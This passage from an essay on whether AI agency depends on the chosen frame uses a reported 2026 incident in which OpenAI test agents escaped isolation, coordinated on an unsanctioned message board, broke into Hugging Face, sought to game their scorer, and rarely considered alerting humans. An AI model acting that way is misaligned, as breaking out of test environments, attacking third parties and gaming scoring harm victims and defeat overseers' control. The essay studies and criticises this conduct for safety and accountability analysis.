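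A language model may also change its plans at once, without retraining, when someone tells it in plain words that its actions now have different effects. OpenAI's agents repeatedly changed their plans in this way during a break-in, which is a much larger-scale test of these ideas.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to isolate from one another and from the internet. Many of them found a way to communicate, and some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's summary of their instructions, the agents were told to hack but not to "leave the building".

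The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. The agents accessed private records and shared them on the board. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out.

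These events and the harm are the same however we describe them. But to explain why the attack happened, we have to decide whether to describe the individual agents, the group, the model they ran on, or the company that ran them.

### One agent at a time

METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in how the test was scored, 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping the other agents. The main motive was learning about the scoring for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. An AI model did this sorting and METR did not check it in detail, so the figures are rough.

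Early reports gave a simpler motive. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had said that its agents broke in to steal solutions. METR's explanation seems better for many of the agents, because they were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be solved in the required way.

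A false belief also helps explain what the agents did. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they thought an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

As with the supply-chain system and its delivery reports, an experiment could settle the disagreement, because the two motives lead to different predictions. If OpenAI had convincingly told the agents that nobody would check their methods, agents trying to fool the scorer would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, while agents that wanted genuine solutions might have attacked anyway.

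The agents' behaviour also resembles what Kenton and colleagues' test looks for. Hundreds of agents changed their plans when they learned that another agent had found a way into Hugging Face's systems. An important coordinator had hoped that those systems were connected to the agents' test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. METR notes that the coordinator's record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have reached the end of its run. Nobody varied these conditions while keeping everything else the same, so this is suggestive evidence rather than a proper application of Kenton and colleagues' test.

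### A group with a common aim

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as having "built an organization", with a hierarchy and management rules. The group aimed to find a general way of fooling the scorer that would help all its members. While the main coordinator was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents who received them often delegated parts of the work. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

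Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Someone who assumed that each agent cared only about its own score would not have predicted this. But one agent gave up an experiment of a kind it had invented because of the risk to its own task. Many of the agents that did volunteer believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose. METR also warns that the AI systems it used for analysis may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

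Kenton and colleagues' method would not show whether this was one agent or hundreds. It assigns decisions that serve the same goal to the same agent, so in one of their examples it counts a human and a robot assistant as a single agent. They consider this a mistake that future work should correct. The boundary is even harder to draw for the agents in July, because they shared some goals and not others.

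Still, the choice of unit affects a safety assessment. A company that tested one agent at a time might conclude that the attack was beyond the agent's abilities. A description of a single agent can avoid this error only if it includes the message board and the other agents in that agent's surroundings. Otherwise it has the same kind of fault as the actor-critic diagram that left out an agent.

### The model and the company

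About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a single internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the research model was the main driver of the incident and the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". On this description, a tendency the model acquired in training caused the incident.

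The agents behaved alike in some ways. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. In about 1,300 records, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. These similarities suggest a common source, though the agents were also reading one another's messages and could have picked up the behaviour that way. One researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

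Other accounts focus on the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, and failed to act on them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI used both kinds of explanation. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, it concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

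The table summarises what changes with the unit. The remedies are the ones each description most naturally suggests.

| Unit | Motive or cause | Remedy | Who answers for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Wanting to learn how the test was scored | Set solvable tasks and stop agents that break the rules | The staff who ran and supervised the test |
| Group | Looking for a way to fool the scorer that all could use | Isolate agents properly and monitor communication between them | Those who let the agents share a system |
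| Model | Tendencies acquired in training | Retrain or withdraw the model | The developer that trained it |
| Company | Putting speed and growth ahead of safety, as California alleges | Change the company's practices, if necessary by court order | OpenAI |

The last column changes less than it appears to, because all the people in it were working for OpenAI and nobody proposes to fine an agent or a model. The choice of unit mainly affects how far responsibility extends within the company, and whether the people who trained the model share it with the people who ran the test.

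### What happened when OpenAI intervened

These descriptions conflict only if they predict different results from the same intervention. Two events in July give some evidence on whether they do, though neither was a controlled experiment.

Earlier agents had been leaving one another messages on a shared system. OpenAI investigated after an outage on 4 July, and two days later it switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the following afternoon new agents were communicating again. Researchers told METR that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May.

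Erasing the board removed one group's means of communication but did not stop another group from forming. This supports an explanation based on the model, since its tendency to communicate persisted after the individual agents and their messages were gone. It also supports an explanation based on the company, which had restarted the tests on a system that still let agents leave messages. Anyone who knew about both the model's tendency and the system's weakness could have predicted the result.

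Then, early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same time for reasons METR could not determine. They included all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack, and the attack then slowed sharply. This suggests that the attack depended on the group, but it doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered, since many ordinary agents had stopped too. The attack had also produced little that would help the agents fool the scorer.

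Nobody has reported testing whether retraining the research model would have prevented the attack. OpenAI deactivated the model and restricted access to it, so METR could not run experiments on it. The behaviour also appeared in agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, though they might not have acted this way without the other agents.

All four descriptions suggest that solvable tasks, better isolation and closer supervision would have made the attack less likely, and this agreement is enough to guide decisions about those interventions. The descriptions could disagree about what would happen if a careful company ran the same model in a much more secure environment. Someone who blames the model would expect it to keep looking for a way out, while someone who blames the company might expect the precautions to be enough. This disagreement matters a great deal for deciding whether to keep using such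 a model. Goal-directedness is objective enough only if frames agree about the interventions that matter, and it has not yet met that standard on this question.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He dismissed talk of "rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Gulf News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as saying it was only one of 80 known incidents.

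Bonta's comparison with ordinary products makes clear that his chosen unit is the people behind a technology. He says that the law is the same for "a car or a toy" and that the people behind a new technology must obey it, according to Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those the state considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

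But the complaint also says that the models "cheat on tasks, conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which few people would say of a car. The state's case against the company relies partly on a prediction about the models, because a weak test environment makes an attack foreseeable only if the models inside it are likely to exploit the weakness.

OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to The Decoder, METR has reported dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, so OpenAI's culture probably doesn't fully explain how its models behave. OpenAI's reply is a weaker defence against the claim that it should have foreseen the attack, because the problem was easier to foresee if the whole industry knew about it.

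Some relational theorists fear that describing AI systems as agents will let companies avoid accountability. The Los Angeles Times quotes OpenAI's statement that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", which could be used that way but doesn't have to be. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), 15 states describe an AI model that gained unauthorised access to several networks, but still hold OpenAI responsible for having "unleashed" it.

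The remedies can also be combined. OpenAI has promised stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and faster intervention when models misbehave. A court could order further changes to how the company supervises its tests. Researchers would still need to find out how the behaviour arose in training, because that affects whether the same precautions would be enough for the next model.

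## Whether frame-dependence favours relational accounts over goal-directed ones

People can describe the Hugging Face break-in as the work of a model, a group of agents or a company, and their choice affects what they recommend. Suppose we also grant critics of goal-directed models that whether anything is an agent depends on a frame, and that sometimes nothing favours one frame over another. It still doesn't follow that agency consists in social relations, as their argument requires. Frame-dependence is also as much a problem for claims about networks as for claims about single systems.

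### Floods and debts

Whether a river is in flood is relative to a description, because it depends on the water level we choose as the threshold. A debt is socially constituted, meaning it exists because of how people treat one another. We can distinguish these two kinds of dependence by asking what has to change for the verdict to change. Abel and colleagues argue that the verdict on whether a system is an agent can change with the frame while everything else stays the same. Timaite and Castelle, who call agency "ontologically relational", hold that it can change with how people treat the system. The verdict could depend on the frame without depending on how people treat the system, so Abel and colleagues could be right even if Timaite and Castelle were wrong.

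A thermostat left running in an abandoned house has nobody to praise it, blame it or expect anything from it. Whether it is an agent still depends on whether any change in its output counts as adapting, or only a change in its rule.

Whoever chooses the frame belongs to a society and uses its language, and a relational theorist could object that this makes agency socially constituted. But the same is true of a geologist who sorts rocks into granite and basalt, so by that reasoning granite would be socially constituted too.

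A better argument from the formal work to a relational account would be that frame-dependence leaves no answer to what agency "really" is, so we should ask instead how people distinguish agents from non-agents. Timaite and Castelle quote a proposal by Anicker and colleagues to replace the first question with the second. But even if the first question has no answer, we can also ask whether treating a system as an agent, in a stated frame, predicts what it will do when someone intervenes. That question has an answer whether or not anyone holds the system to account.

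Not all relational writers want to replace the old question in the same way. Suchman opens *Agencies in Technology Design* with the theorist Karen Barad's line that agency is "not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world". This describes a process in the world, which is not obviously the same as a licence that people grant.

### The symmetry objection

Critics often say that agency is spread over a network, such as a drone, its operator and the officer who ordered the strike. But someone has to decide whether the network also includes the manufacturer or the voters who elected the government, which variables describe it, what counts as its goal and what counts as adapting. If choices like these make it arbitrary to call the drone an agent, calling the network an agent is just as arbitrary.

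Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give this symmetry objection some mathematical support, although their aim is to determine when a group of agents forms a single collective agent. They start with a detailed model in which each member acts separately, and look for a simpler model in which the group acts as one. The simpler model must give the same results as the detailed one under the interventions it represents.

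Modelling a group as an agent requires choosing variables, a utility function and a notion of rationality. If the utility function is constant, all outcomes are equally good and anything counts as an agent. A reward of zero causes the same problem for single systems.

Two colleagues choosing between an old computer program and a new one illustrate the role of rationality. Each gains 1 if both use the old program, 2 if both use the new one, and nothing if their programs differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick the new program. But if each colleague only responds to what the other is already doing, they can get stuck with the old one, because whoever switches alone gets nothing. They then don't behave as one agent, even though they want the same thing. If each expects the other to follow, they both switch, as a single agent would. Whether they behave as one agent isn't arbitrary,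 because it depends on how they actually reason, but observers who consider only one kind of reasoning could get it wrong.

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. The citizens of each country had different preferences about pollution and voted on how much their country should produce. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. For comparison, they measured the error from assuming that pollution would stay the same.

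| Voting rule | How each country decides | Error if countries are agents | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Picks the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens, using payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | Adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | Follows one citizen chosen at random | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first result is not surprising, because under that rule the citizens' preferences add up to exactly the kind of utility function that the model assumes a country has. The median vote is a better test because it doesn't guarantee such a utility function, yet treating the countries as agents still reduced the error by about 89 per cent. Under a random dictator, the agent model did about 9 per cent worse than assuming no change. Each country acts like an agent in each round, because it does what one of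 its citizens would want, but it may act like a different agent in the next round.

The researchers used much the same model for all three rules, so the differences come mainly from how the countries vote. This is good evidence that group agency can depend on a frame and still be testable. But a critic who accepts this kind of evidence about countries can't dismiss the same kind of evidence about a single AI system just because it depends on a frame.

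Jørgensen and colleagues also address the actor-critic system, which Kenton and colleagues drew both as two agents and as one without showing how the diagrams were related. They prove that, for a single decision, the one-agent diagram is a valid simplification of the two-agent diagram. Suppose the room becomes warm 90 per cent of the time if the heater is on and 20 per cent of the time if it is off, and the reward is 1 for a warm room and 0 otherwise. An accurate critic forecasts an average reward of 0.9 with the heater on and 0.2 with it off, so the actor turns it on. A single agent seeking the reward would compare the same two numbers. If someone rewired the heater, the numbers would change in the same way in both descriptions.

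An analyst who starts with the detailed diagram can therefore derive the single agent and its incentive to control the room, at least when the critic's forecasts are perfect. Moving to the wider unit reveals a danger here, but it does so by revealing that unit's goal.

### Andrew without his fax machine

Relational theorists can reply that they never claimed to have found the one correct unit. Myhre (2013), in *Cutting and Connecting*, credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with pointing out in 1996 that the idea of a network does not determine where to stop tracing connections, although every analysis has to stop somewhere. Callon and Law (1997), in *After the individual in society*, write that actors are "both networks and points". One of their examples is a 1970s French project to build an electric car, which involved fuel cells, town councils, ministries and car makers. A customer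 in a showroom would have seen only a car.

The symmetry objection doesn't refute these writers, because they raised the problem themselves. But if network and point descriptions are equally appropriate, nobody can reject a risk model merely because it treats an AI system as a point. Timaite and Castelle can't easily reply that both descriptions are appropriate, because they call the individual unit incoherent rather than one option among several.

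Callon and Law's best argument against treating the individual as the agent is a thought experiment about Andrew, the director of a large British laboratory. Andrew sees from a table of working hours that an important project has too few staff, and wants to act before it falls behind. If he lost his telephones, fax machine, secretary and reports, and his staff started treating him as a porter, he could no longer make such plans. Callon and Law conclude that strategic action belongs to the whole arrangement and not to Andrew.

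The experiment shows that Andrew needs the arrangement, and goal-directed models already allow for that need. Bengio and colleagues hold that a system is dangerous only if it has affordances as well as goals, and Andrew has lost most of his affordances. To find out whether his aims matter too, we would have to keep the office as it is and replace him with a director who doesn't care about the project. If the project then stayed short of staff, an account that left out Andrew's goal would have missed something important. Some systems can also rebuild the arrangements they need. New agents at OpenAI were exchanging messages again soon after the company erased the earlier agents' message board.

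Callon and Law make a further concession to their opponents when they compare strategic action to a self-regulating loop that, to some extent, draws its own boundary between inside and outside. They stress that this is only one possible arrangement, and that others, such as nuclear power plants, work more like predictable machines. But if some systems help to draw their own boundaries, anyone modelling those systems has a reason to use the same boundaries.

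### Who draws the boundary

Critics may also say they care less about finding the right boundary than about who draws it and what happens as a result. Myhre describes a case from anthropology that shows why this matters. Bronisław Malinowski studied colonial Africa as a meeting of separate cultures, which made conflict look like something that happened between cultures, and contact look purely destructive. Max Gluckman objected and put colonial officials and their subjects in the same frame, so he could study how they cooperated as well as how they fought.

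Researchers in the New Guinea Highlands began with models of descent groups that anthropologists had developed in Africa. The models helped at first, but when the highlanders didn't fit them, researchers tended to treat this as a puzzle about the highlanders rather than a fault in the models. In 1962 the anthropologist John Barnes warned that the evidence was weakening "the African mirage in New Guinea".

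Frame-dependence is a good reason to look for similar mirages in AI research. But Myhre also says that anthropologists can and must test their concepts against their material. The African models fit the material poorly, and researchers could discover this without knowing who had introduced the models or why.

We can't judge how well a frame predicts by learning why someone chose it. An insurer has a financial interest in calling a house a fire risk, but the wiring may still be faulty. A company might call its product an agent to avoid blame, and the product might still pursue a goal its makers did not intend.

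### Accountability and driving tests

The third reply is that we can hold people accountable without measuring anyone's agency. In *Located accountabilities in technology production*, Suchman (2002) examines the boundary between technology's developers and users, and contrasts design from "the view from nowhere" with "located accountability", in which designers answer for their own part in the work. Timaite and Castelle point to legal scholars who think vicarious liability can cover AI agents, which have no money of their own to pay for damage. Under vicarious liability, an employer may have to pay for harm that an employee causes at work, and a court can decide this without asking how much agency the employee has.

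This is convincing as an argument about blame, but it makes frame-dependence irrelevant to the critics' case. If accountability doesn't depend on any measured property, then whether agency is frame-dependent doesn't matter to accountability.

Blame is also not enough for the licences that Timaite and Castelle want public bodies to issue. Authorities usually require a test before they grant a driving licence, because they want to know how the driver will behave on the road. A body that licensed AI agents would need similar evidence of how the agents will behave. Anicker and colleagues' criteria for agency include the abilities that people attribute to a system, but the system may lack those abilities or have others that nobody noticed.

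### What modellers have to justify

Frame-dependence helps the critics in a more limited way, because anyone who draws a boundary around an AI model has to justify that boundary. "The model did it" is an incomplete explanation if the modeller left the developers out without giving a reason.

A goal-directed model can still include developers' choices. Timaite and Castelle discuss a 2021 paper in which Kenton and others traced deception and manipulation by language models to designers who had specified a task badly. Timaite and Castelle accept that this holds people accountable, and object mainly that it leaves the word "agent" with little meaning. A modeller leaves out developers' choices when they treat the system's goal as given and don't ask where it came from.

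The critics have a stronger case when harms appear only in groups. Jørgensen and colleagues cite research in which AI agents that each acted rationally used up a shared resource, and warn that agents whose abilities are harmless individually might combine them in a cyberattack. They also consider debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against one another to help people judge who is right. If the debaters collude, they may become a collective agent with an aim of its own, and the method could fail. Testing each debater alone might not reveal this.

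One of their theorems gives two conditions that together prevent a group from being a collective agent, except in the trivial sense in which anything can be one. The first is that no member changes its way of responding when something else in the system works differently. The second is that the simpler model keeps all the distinctions in the information the group acts on. An auditor might take too much reassurance from this theorem, because a set of trained models with fixed policies could meet both conditions and still do a great deal of damage together.

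These dangers are a reason to study groups, but not to stop talking about goals. Jørgensen and colleagues' collective agents have utility functions and are defined without reference to blame or duty.

### When the agent frame predicts best

The voting simulation also shows why someone might prefer the simpler frame even when a more detailed one is available. Solving the full model means finding a pollution level for each country at which none of the 1,000 citizens wants to vote differently, while the simpler model has only five agents. Jørgensen and colleagues add that a detailed model is often a black box in which we can't try out new interventions, and that a question like "how would country A react if country B adopts policy X?" is easier to answer if countries are agents. To build the simpler model, though, they had to train a neural network on 1,000 examples to learn how changes in the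 citizens' preferences affected each country's preferences.

The choice is similar for a single AI system. As with the thermostat and its designers, looking at the people who built the system may be the best way to predict next year's version but a poor way to predict what the current one will do tonight. If treating the system as an agent predicts tonight's behaviour better, the modeller has no reason to give up that frame just because someone chose it. If it predicts worse, as with the random dictator, the modeller should look for another frame.

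### Joining relations with goals

Some writers want a theory that includes both relational and goal-directed accounts. In *Agency in the Age of AI*, Samarth Swarup starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory, in which an agent chooses goals and makes partial plans to achieve them. Swarup then imagines an adversary who wants to reduce someone's agency. The adversary could block the person's actions, disrupt their planning, influence what they want, convince them that their aims are hopeless, feed them misinformation or leave them with only bad options.

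Some of these need no adversary. For example, someone who takes a programming course may find at the end that AI tools have removed most of the programming jobs. Swarup concludes that we need to study several agents at once to understand agency, though we can still speak of a single agent's agency.

Swarup finds the relational part of the theory in work by the sociologists Mustafa Emirbayer and Ann Mische, who divide human agency into three parts: reusing past patterns of thought and action, imagining possible courses of action, and judging which to take. Swarup notes that the first two closely resemble a planner's library of old plans and its drafts of new ones. The main difference is that Emirbayer and Mische put more weight on social interaction, especially when people judge what to do.

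This makes the two traditions look surprisingly compatible, but they still disagree about measurement. Swarup wants to measure how much an attack reduces someone's agency, while Timaite and Castelle deny that agency is a quantity. Swarup avoids part of the conflict by rejecting a single scale, since it makes little sense to ask whether a doctor has more agency than a lawyer. The theory is still a research plan, and Swarup admits that some of the most promising measures are hard to apply to all but the simplest agents. It also deals mostly with threats to human agency, so it doesn't test whether AI systems have dangerous goals.

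*Extended Creativity* describes several levels of agency, including choosing among alternatives and, at a higher level, acting with a purpose. People often attribute purpose to a system, but it may not be intrinsic to the system. Researchers could test whether a system chooses among alternatives, and ask people whether they think it acts with a purpose. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) takes its idea of intention from Bratman, and allows an intention to belong to the person, the chatbot or both together.

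Jørgensen and colleagues have the most developed account of how groups and goals fit together, but it leaves out the accountability that Timaite and Castelle consider essential. Jørgensen and colleagues' method could include it. Researchers could run a simulation like the one with the five countries, vary who pays for the damage an AI system does, and check whether developers build a different system and whether that system behaves differently. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would turn a claim about what agency is into a prediction about what people and machines do, which could then be compared with the predictions of a model based only on the system's goals.
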